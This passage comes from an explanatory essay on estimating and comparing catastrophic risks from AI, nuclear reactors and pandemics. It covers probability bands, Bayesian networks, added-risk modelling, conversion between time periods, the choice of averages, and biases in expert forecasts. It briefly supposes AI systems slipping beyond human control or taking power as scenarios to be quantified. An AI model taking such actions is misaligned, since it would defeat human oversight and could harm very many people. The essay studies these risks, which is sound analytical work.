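- **Impact domains:** the parts of the world it could harm.

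In each category, the assessors ask what could go wrong because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. They also look for combinations. For example, a system that knows a lot about viruses may be fairly harmless until it can also order laboratory supplies.

The assessors then trace pathways forward from a feature of the system to the harm it might cause, and backward from a harm to the features that would make it possible. They also consider how society might spread or amplify the damage. At this stage they use test results as well. If the hazard is unauthorised access to private data, for example, they use the analysis to identify possible ways in and the test results to determine which of them the system can exploit.

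Next, each scenario gets a likelihood and a severity. The method uses broad bands for both, because there is too little data for exact figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a matrix with ten levels, in which severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. They also give the formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

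If the three probabilities were 50%, 2% and 1%, the result would be 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. An assessor who can't choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 may still be confident about the order of magnitude. The last step is to collect the scenarios in a report card, with the evidence and assumptions behind each rating.

Broad probability bands are a sensible response to poor data, but they make the combined probability very uncertain. Suppose ten scenarios each have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If they are all at the bottom of the band and always happen together, the probability that at least one happens is 0.1%. If they are all at the top and no two can both happen, it is 10%.

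However, Murray and colleagues warn that the wide search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. It also relies partly on tests that can only establish the minimum a system is able to do. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that when testers fail to get a system to do something dangerous, they have not shown that it can't. Their method includes a place to record the assumption that it can't, but no way to check whether that assumption is true.

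### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Bayesian networks handle shared causes much more easily than simple fault trees do.

In the earlier example, arrows would run from "developers race" to scenarios A, B and C. Suppose a fourth arrow runs to "serious AI accident", which has a 60% chance during a race and a 10% chance otherwise. If such an accident happens, the probability of a race rises from 10% to

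(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%,

and the chance of at least one of the three catastrophes rises from 3.16% to 12.6%. The accident doesn't have to be a step towards any of them. It raises the total because it is evidence of a cause they share, and an analyst who had treated the scenarios as unrelated would miss this.

However, the tables can require many probabilities. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of causes, and in principle each needs its own probability. Jackson and colleagues list this among the method's main weaknesses, along with the difficulty of getting reliable estimates from experts. If the analyst leaves out an arrow, the network will also treat two events as unrelated, however carefully the tables are filled in.

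### How much risk does AI add?

For dangers that existed before AI, such as hacking and epidemics, it is often more useful to ask how much risk AI adds than how likely a catastrophe is. This *added risk* is the risk with AI minus the baseline risk without it.

The organisation SaferAI has developed a method for this, which Murray and colleagues describe in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that together represent the danger, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
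2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate the factors for a world where attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI reached a given score.
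6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The four factors multiply, so modest changes in each can produce a large change in the total. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises those numbers to 120 groups, six attacks, 3% and $1.1 million, the expected damage more than doubles to about $23.8 million a year, even though no single factor rises by more than half.

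AI adds $13.8 million in this example, or 58% of the new total, even if criminals use AI in every attack. Attributing all the damage from those attacks to AI would include the $10 million of damage that criminals would have done anyway.

In the last step, a computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. The results form a curve showing the chance of each level of damage, much like the curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

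Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They took the baseline from past attacks and intelligence on hackers, and used two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. Nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then made new estimates. For wider coverage, the team also had language models play the part of experts, and a human specialist checked the models' estimates of AI's effects for implausible values.

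In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. The expected damage rose significantly further when AI was assumed to reliably solve every task in the two tests. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse.

These results are very uncertain, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The specialists' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also varied more as the test tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems.

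Multiplying the factors widens the range further. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each of the four is within a factor of three of its best guess. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a ratio scale, the 90% range for the damage runs from a ninth of the best guess to nine times it. If all four errors go in the same direction, the range runs from 1/81 of the best guess to 81 times it.

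The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the specialists' and had narrower ranges. The narrower ranges aren't a good reason to trust the models more, since their estimates differed most from the specialists' on the hardest tasks.

The results also describe the AI of 2025. The method should handle newer systems, because an analyst can look up the risk for a higher test score. But once an AI can solve every task in a test, its score can't rise any further, and analysts need a harder test and new estimates from experts. The baseline also gets harder to check as criminals use AI more, because there is less opportunity to observe what happens without it.

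### Epidemics: a forecast and a laboratory trial

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median specialist put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. If both figures are right, AI would account for 80% of the 1.5% risk.

The median specialist in the survey also thought that protections on AI models, together with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genes, could bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline from that figure would understate AI's share, because screening would also lower the baseline by stopping some attackers who never used AI. If the baseline fell to 0.15%, AI would still be adding 0.25 points, not 0.1.

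Forecasts like these assume that an AI's skill on tests becomes a skill people can use in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use language models as well as the internet, while others had only the internet.

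Only about four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the key tasks. When the team pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into capable virologists, which is a reason to doubt that a high test score alone would raise the risk fivefold. It is much weaker evidence about a moderate effect, because so few people finished. It also did not test whether AI helps trained scientists. By October 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old, so the trial can't rule out a much larger effect from current models.

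Even a precise trial result would not give the added risk of an epidemic, because an analyst would still need to know how many people would try to cause one and what else might stop them. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Halstead and Righetti that connect people's ability to make a virus with the risk of an epidemic. Halstead and Righetti ask, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. A trial could measure the ten-point increase, but estimating how much it would raise the risk of an epidemic depends on judgement.

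### Counting an AI-assisted pandemic twice

In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) list AI and biotechnology as "technology disasters", bioterrorism as "large-scale violence" and pandemics as "natural disasters". A pandemic started by a terrorist who used AI to engineer a virus could fit all four entries. An analyst who gave each entry its own probability and added them up could count that pandemic four times.

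A simpler invented example has only two hazards, AI and pandemics. Suppose that over the next century AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe without a pandemic, an AI-assisted pandemic has a 2% chance of doing so, and all other pandemics together have a 4% chance. If at most one of these can happen, the correct total is 3% + 2% + 4% = 9%.

| | Overlapping lists | One entry for each route | Baseline plus added risk |
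|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Pandemics | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| AI-assisted pandemics | Included in both | 2% | Divided between the two |
| **Sum** | **11%** | **9%** | **9%** |

In the overlapping lists, the 2% appears under both AI and pandemics, so the sum is two points too high.

One way to avoid this is to give every route exactly one entry. The AI-assisted pandemics can have their own entry, as in the table, or go under one of the two hazards. This choice changes the ranking but not the total. If they go under AI, the risk is 5% for AI and 4% for pandemics, so AI looks more dangerous. If they go under pandemics, the risk is 3% for AI and 6% for pandemics, so AI looks half as dangerous. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell how much of it comes from this choice.

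The alternative is to start with the baseline and count only the risk that AI adds. Suppose half of the AI-assisted pandemics would have happened without AI. The baseline risk from pandemics is then 4% + 1% = 5%, and AI adds 3% + 1% = 4%. The added risk is harder to estimate, since someone has to judge what the attackers could have done without AI, but it is the better measure for deciding whether to restrict an AI system.

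It also allows for the possibility that AI reduces some dangers. Baum and Barrett point out that a safe superintelligence might help prevent other catastrophes, so anyone deciding whether to launch one should also consider the risks of not launching it. A less advanced system might also help, by speeding up vaccine development. If that cut the risk from other pandemics by one percentage point, AI's net added risk would fall from 4% to 3%, and the total from 9% to 8%.

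## How are two estimates put on the same scale?

After multiplying out each scenario and removing the double counting, an analyst has a probability for each danger. Two correct probabilities are comparable only if six things match.

| What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction in one estimate, the death of a tenth of humanity in the other |
| Period | A century against a year |
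| Unit of exposure | Every AI system in the world against a single reactor |
| People at risk | All of humanity against one person who lives near a plant |
| Safeguards | Controls that have already failed against controls that may still work |
| Kind of average | A mean against a median |

Outcomes measured in deaths are fairly easy to put on the same scale. Disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity include extinction, so extinction can't be more likely than such a disaster. If the chance of such a disaster is 4%, and one in twenty goes on to kill everyone, the chance of extinction is 0.2%. A lasting loss of control over AI is harder to place because it might kill nobody. To rank it against a reactor accident, someone has to decide how many deaths would be equally bad, which data can't settle.

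Who is at risk matters because nuclear engineers often calculate the danger to one individual. In the EPRI example described earlier, a neighbour's yearly risk of early death was more than 600,000 times smaller than the yearly chance of a large release. Extinction has no such gap, because a 0.1% risk to humanity is also a 0.1% risk to each person. The plant would therefore look far safer if the risk of extinction were compared with a neighbour's risk than if it were compared with the chance of a large release.

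Safeguards can change a figure just as much. In the invented plant described earlier, containment made a large release ten times rarer than core damage. An AI estimate that starts with a system already beyond human control leaves out the equivalent step. The analyst can either account for the chance that the controls hold or compare the AI estimate with one for a reactor whose containment has already failed.

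### Yearly risk and long-run risk

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)ᵀ. The probability of at least one disaster in T years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

To go from the long-run probability to the yearly one, the analyst rearranges the formula:

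p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 10% risk over a century works out at 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105% a year. Dividing by 100 gives 0.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut fails for larger risks. For example, multiplying a yearly risk of 2% by 100 gives an impossible 200% over a century, when the correct answer is 87%.

The formula also gives the wrong answer if the analyst averages uncertain rates before using it. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, which the formula turns into 63% over a century. But the risk over the century is equally likely to be zero or 87%, so the correct figure is about 43%. The analyst should therefore convert each possible rate before averaging.

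A steady yearly accident rate suits reactors fairly well, because a reactor that gets through this year safely will start the next one with much the same pumps, operators and earthquake risk. Age and refits change the rate, but usually slowly.

Very powerful AI may arrive only once. Suppose the century's whole 10% risk falls in the ten years after companies first deploy systems that could take power. The risk is then about 1.05% in each of those years and zero in the other ninety. Spreading the 10% evenly over the century gives a steady rate of 0.105% a year, which is about ten times too low during those ten years and too high in every other year.

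Extending a short forecast is just as risky. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 1%, the formula gives 9.6% for a century, but only if every decade is as dangerous as the first. The century's total might be barely above 1% if people learn to control these systems, or it could be far above 9.6% if the systems keep getting more powerful and control doesn't improve. It is therefore safer to keep the AI estimate in its original period and convert the reactor estimate to match, since the reactor's rate is steadier.

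### From one reactor to the whole world

Engineers give the risk per reactor-year, while most AI forecasts cover the whole world. If each of N similar and independent reactors has a chance p of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula with reactors in place of years. When p is tiny, this is almost exactly N × p.

The analyst could instead divide the worldwide AI risk by the number of AI systems, but it is hard to decide what counts as one system. A developer may run a million copies of one model. If the model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, so the copies are much less independent than reactors in different countries. Multiplying the risk per copy by a million could therefore greatly exaggerate the total. Using a worldwide figure for both technologies avoids this problem.

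Which estimate is useful depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to license one more reactor needs to know that reactor's risk, and the total for the world's fleet is of little use. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the release adds. Worldwide totals are useful for other decisions, such as how much a country should spend on each danger.

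### A worked comparison

All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose an AI scenario has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if a certain hazard arises, and the hazard has a 5% chance of arising in the next ten years. If catastrophe can happen only through this hazard, its probability is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% for the decade, or about 0.1% a year. The catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

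The world has 400 reactors, and each has a 1 in a million chance of a large radioactive release in a year, so together they have a 0.04% chance a year. Nine out of ten releases eventually kill 1,000 people each, and the tenth kills 16,000, so the average is 2,500 deaths per release.

| | AI scenario | 400 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Original figure | 20% if the hazard arises | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
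| Chance in ten years | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance in one year | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Deaths if it happens | 800 million | 2,500 on average |
| Expected deaths a year | 800,000 | 1 |

The original figures differ by a factor of 200,000. After conversion, the AI catastrophe is only two and a half times as likely as a large release. A reader who saw just those two rows might miss that the AI catastrophe kills 320,000 times as many people, and so conclude that the dangers are similar.

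The period and the unit of exposure now match, but the outcomes still don't. The analyst could match them by estimating the probability that the reactors kill 800 million people, but that probability is practically zero, and the comparison would leave out every accident that reactors might really have. The usual solution is to show likelihood and severity together.

### Curves and expected deaths

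Kaplan and Garrick's curve of likelihood against damage is called a *frequency-consequence curve* when it shows the yearly chance of at least a given number of deaths. Analysts normally draw it with both scales in powers of ten because the numbers cover a wide range. A few points from the invented example show its shape.

| Deaths | Yearly chance of at least this many: AI scenario | Yearly chance of at least this many: reactors |
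|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 800 million | 0.1% | 0 |

The reactor curve falls in steps and then stops, while the AI curve is flat all the way to 800 million. The two dangers are therefore alike only at the low end.

The AI line is flat partly because little work went into the estimate, which covers only one disaster of one size. A fuller analysis would include smaller AI accidents, which are probably more common, so the curve would start higher and slope downwards. The reactor curve's zeros are no more realistic, because they appear only where the analyst listed no accident that killed more than 16,000 people.

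A curve drawn as a single line also doesn't show how uncertain each point is, so engineers often draw a band around it. The band for the AI scenario might cover several powers of ten, so parts of it could lie above or below the reactor curve.

*Expected deaths* reduce the whole curve to one number. The analyst multiplies each yearly probability by the deaths it would cause and adds up the results. For the reactors, that is

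0.00036 × 1,000 + 0.00004 × 16,000 = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 death a year,

and for the AI scenario it is 0.001 × 800 million = 800,000 a year.

This is the easiest display to use in a budget, because it roughly indicates how much it is worth paying to reduce each danger. But, as Kaplan and Garrick warned, it does not distinguish a steady loss from a rare disaster. The world's roads kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, so on this measure the AI scenario is about two thirds as bad as road traffic. Society can keep functioning despite road deaths every year, terrible as they are for the families, but nobody knows whether it could do so after losing 800 million people at once.

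Expected deaths also make the ranking almost independent of the AI probability. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 1,000, the AI scenario would still cause eight expected deaths a year, against one for the reactors. People who think the scenario could happen may find this reassuring, since they don't need a precise probability to know which danger is greater. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 100 million from 1 in 100 billion, and that the second would reverse the ranking. This method would also rank almost any scenario first if its assumed death toll were large enough.

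Both displays leave out harm that isn't measured in deaths. The Fukushima accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed few people, if any. A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would not appear on the curve. Extinction would appear as about 8 billion deaths, ten times the toll in the example, but many philosophers think it would be much more than ten times as bad because nobody would be left to rebuild or have descendants.

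### Which average?

An estimate from several people, or from one unsure person, has to be some kind of average. The choice of average can matter more than any of the conversions above. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, the mean answer to the main extinction question was more than three times the median.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, examines the chance that AGI escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that somebody builds it. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that worry about AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They gave a probability for each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument. The averages for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, and the average answer to a direct question about the whole risk was 23.2%.

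Bates then tried a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is a *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n numbers. The ordinary *arithmetic mean* is their sum divided by n.

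Many results were low because one low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at the last step can't raise it. Bates concluded that people who work on AI risk had been overestimating this kind of catastrophe, and that it was more likely than not that "we live in a world" where the risk is below 3%.

The main objection is that a geometric mean is the wrong number to act on. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 20% risk of catastrophe and one with a 0.02% risk. The two means are

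- arithmetic: (20% + 0.02%) / 2 ≈ 10%
- geometric: √(0.20 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.6%

By the law of total probability, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.02%, or about 10%, the arithmetic mean. If people faced a hundred situations like this, about fifty would carry the 20% risk, and about ten of those would end in disaster. Using the geometric mean, we would expect fewer than one. Someone who relied on it would refuse to pay 1% of the possible loss to remove the danger, even though the expected loss is about 10%.

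Another problem with taking the geometric mean of probabilities is that the results for catastrophe and no catastrophe may not add up to 100%. In the same two worlds, the chances of avoiding catastrophe are 80% and 99.98%, and their geometric mean is 89.4%. Adding the 0.6% for catastrophe gives a total of only 90%. Bates avoided this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and converting the result back to a probability. For the two worlds this gives 0.7%, which is almost as far from the arithmetic mean as 0.6% is.

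The objection applies to the essay's results. Their arithmetic mean is about 9.7%. The 5% of results that were 50% or higher contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points of that, which is more than the 1.6% figure.

The comparison with alien civilisations doesn't help much either. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is five billion, yet there is a 50% chance of an empty sky. The average *number* of civilisations is therefore a poor guide to the *probability* of seeing one, whereas the analyst in the AI case is averaging probabilities, and their arithmetic mean is the probability of the event.

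Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower that mean by itself. Take a chain of two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, just as Bates would expect. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, exactly what an analyst would get from 50% × 50%, while their geometric mean is 9%. (The essay's 18.7% doesn't match its 9.7% in this way because the averages for its individual steps are apparently geometric means of odds too.)

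If the steps share a cause, the arithmetic mean rises, as in the earlier example of the two camps of experts. Picking a different respondent for each step breaks that link, so the method combines six pessimistic answers only by chance, even if some respondents are pessimistic about every step. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are related.

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are different people's opinions than when they describe different ways the world might be. Suppose an outsider who knows little says 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and would still be about 5% if the insider said 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1% to 0.3%, so it makes more use of what the insider knows. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää et al.,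 2014) compared ways of pooling the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and found that the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean of probabilities.

That is good evidence about geopolitical questions, which are answered within months, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe, where nobody can score the forecasts. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that argues for the arithmetic mean, considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 5.5%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, 5.5% is the correct answer, for the same reason as in the example of the two worlds. If each knows something the other doesn't, 3.2% may be closer. An analyst could reasonably use the geometric mean to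 pool the experts' opinions on a question, but should still use the arithmetic mean over any uncertainty that remains when making a decision.

Bates cared more about the spread of the results than about the 1.6%, and the essay is persuasive on that point. A government might accept very expensive restrictions on AI if it knew the risk was 20%, but might need few if it knew the risk was 0.02%. Neither policy is obvious from a mean of 10%, and research that showed which risk is the real one could be very valuable. Open Philanthropy gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its 2023 contest, but said the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

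The choice of average also affects the reactors in the worked comparison. Suppose the engineers' figure of 1 in a million is a geometric mean, because they think the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The arithmetic mean is then about 5 in a million, and the yearly risk from 400 reactors rises from 0.04% to 0.2%. That is twice the 0.1% for the AI scenario, so changing the average reverses which event looks more likely.

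## How reliable are the numbers that go into the comparison?

If an estimate is bad, changing the method of averaging won't make it accurate. Most probabilities in AI scenarios, and many of those for nuclear war and laboratory accidents, come from people's judgement. Psychologists have found that such judgements change when a question describes the same event differently.

### Detailed stories seem more likely

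Adding a detail to a story can't raise its probability, but it often makes the story more believable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second group's figure was more than three times as high, even though its scenario can't happen unless the first group's does.

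Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. They found it again when 245 students estimated the chance of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The students who read only about a flood gave 2.2%, while those who read about a flood caused by an earthquake in California gave 3.1%.

In a better-known version, students read a description of a politically active woman named Linda, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. One objection is that they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That doesn't explain the Istanbul result well, because each forecaster there saw only one version of the event. Training in statistics reduces this mistake but doesn't eliminate it. When students rated the two statements on a nine-point scale, 82% of undergraduates made the mistake, compared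 with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together, so they start from the conditional estimate and don't lower it enough. In the first worked example, someone who started from the conditional 20% and lowered it only to 5% would still have an estimate five times the correct 1%. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by judging how naturally each event follows from the one before.

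### Longer lists get higher totals

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general theory, that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Breaking a description into its parts, which they called unpacking, usually raises the judged probability. For example, people give a higher figure for death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than for death from "natural causes". Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers the figure for the event itself.

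Experts also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when its members are listed separately. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and for "none of the above". The other half were given the same options plus three more diagnoses. The first group gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The second group's probabilities for the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" added up to 69%. The average probability for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

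The same thing could easily happen with AI. An analyst who replaces "an AI catastrophe" with a list of engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, accidental wars and takeovers will probably get a higher total. One who lists many ways for humanity to survive, as Cappelen and colleagues did with their four survival stories, may get a lower one. Either change can happen without any new evidence. But a list may also remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, so the higher figure isn't always less accurate.

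A comparison that asks different people about different hazards has a further problem. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them about one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
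| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| **Sum** | **164%** |

The four outcomes cover every possibility and can't overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. If AI specialists judged only the risk from AI, nuclear specialists only the risk from war, and so on, each group might overestimate its own hazard in the same way.

However, asking about an outcome doesn't always inflate its estimated probability. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of a group of medical students how likely a patient was to survive his hospital stay, and the other half how likely he was to die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that judged probabilities can also add up to less than 100%. An analyst therefore can't correct an AI estimate by dividing it by a standard factor.

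### Missing branches

A fault tree protects against some of these errors because the analyst has to multiply and add the probabilities, but someone still has to think of the branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

One study used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that had three of the branches removed. They should have counted all the cars from the missing branches under "all other problems", but their estimate for that category increased by only about half as much as it should have. People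 who weren't mechanics did much worse.

Knowing more about cars therefore reduced the error without removing it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still gave too little weight to the missing causes.

The mechanics knew that the car had failed and only had to judge how likely each cause was. A risk analyst who adds up scenarios to find the total probability can make a larger error, because a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total. Barrett and Baum's "other" branches are a sensible precaution, but the experiment suggests that people will give them too low a probability.

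### Do the errors cancel out?

These errors can make an AI estimate too high or too low. A vivid story or a long list of dangers tends to raise it. Leaving out pathways to catastrophe tends to lower it, and the multiple-stage fallacy discussed earlier can do the same. One study can contain both kinds of error, for example if it overestimates the probability of a detailed takeover scenario and omits a gradual loss of human power.

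The errors matter more for a comparison because they don't affect every technology equally. An engineer who has counted failed generators doesn't have to judge how believable a failure sounds. The engineer also works with frequencies, and Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts estimates of frequency less than estimates of probability. The main danger for reactor studies is a missing branch, as it was for Rasmussen's team.

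Estimates of nuclear war risk are subject to nearly all the same errors as estimates of AI risk. The Istanbul forecasters were judging the kind of crisis that might lead to nuclear war. In the dispute over engineered influenza, Fouchier divided safety into separate precautions, and his estimated risk fell with each one. That doesn't prove that unpacking misled him, but an estimate built from a long list of safeguards deserves as much suspicion as one built from a long list of dangers.

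Even a long historical record leaves room for judgement. Beard and colleagues note that one widely cited estimate of the chance of a supereruption is higher than most others, and that volcanologists often consider it too pessimistic. They also quote a researcher's conclusion that the chance of another extreme solar storm is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". But these disputes are about how to interpret events that have happened, whereas people who disagree about the risk of an AI takeover have to imagine one.

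### Asking about AI beside other rare events

The wording of a question can change an answer much more than any of these experiments suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the question only asked for a probability, the median answer was a few per cent. When it included the odds of other rare events as examples, which gave no information about AI, the median fell by a factor of more than 100,000, to less than one in ten million.

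One explanation is that people asked for a percentage rarely think of numbers below 1%. Someone who means "extremely unlikely" may write 1% or 2% because those seem like the smallest sensible answers. The examples show respondents that they can also answer one in a million. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which fits this explanation.

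But the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If the true risk is 5%, the examples made the public's estimate far worse. Respondents who see a list of very rare events may also infer that AI extinction belongs among them, which is what they were supposed to judge for themselves. Lichtenstein and colleagues could check their participants' answers against actual deaths, but nobody can do that for extinction.

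This is a serious problem for anyone who compares hazards by survey. A questionnaire that lists AI with asteroids and volcanoes gives respondents the kind of reference points that lowered the public's estimate, while a questionnaire about AI alone does not. If the AI figure comes from one and the asteroid figure from the other, part of the gap between them may come from the questionnaires' format. Asking about every hazard in the same way would help, as would repeating the survey in a different format to see whether the ranking changes.

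The finding concerns the public, so specialists may be less easily swayed. The results for doctors and mechanics suggest that expertise reduces errors of this kind but doesn't remove them.

### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether discussion would bring people's forecasts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, read other teams' arguments and then revised their forecasts. Prizes rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. For questions that nobody could score for decades, participants also predicted what the others would say.

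After months of argument, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

Each group had a reason to discount the other's opinion. A superforecaster could argue that people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so the specialists were not a neutral sample. A specialist could argue that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars, and that many of them knew little about AI. Both objections are reasonable, but we can't tell from either one whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

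In a later project, published in 2024, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. They had more time to study each other's arguments, but the gap between their estimates hardly changed. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

They disagreed much less about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the medians were about 40% and 30%. The sceptics generally expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to have more time to adapt. They also wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that the world was about to change drastically. Few observable developments by 2030 would have settled these differences, which helps explain why debate achieved so little.

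### How accurate were they about AI progress?

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Four of the questions were about AI tests. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. One question asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

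The specialists were therefore less wrong about AI progress, which is a reason to give their views on it somewhat more weight. But four questions aren't many, and the results are connected because the same advances in AI improved several of the scores. One surprise about the speed of progress could have made all four forecasts inaccurate.

Forecasters can also expect too much from AI. Those who lowered their estimates of an outbreak after seeing the laboratory trial's results had apparently expected language models to help beginners more than the models did. People may underestimate how quickly AI systems pass tests and still overestimate how much the systems change what people can do.

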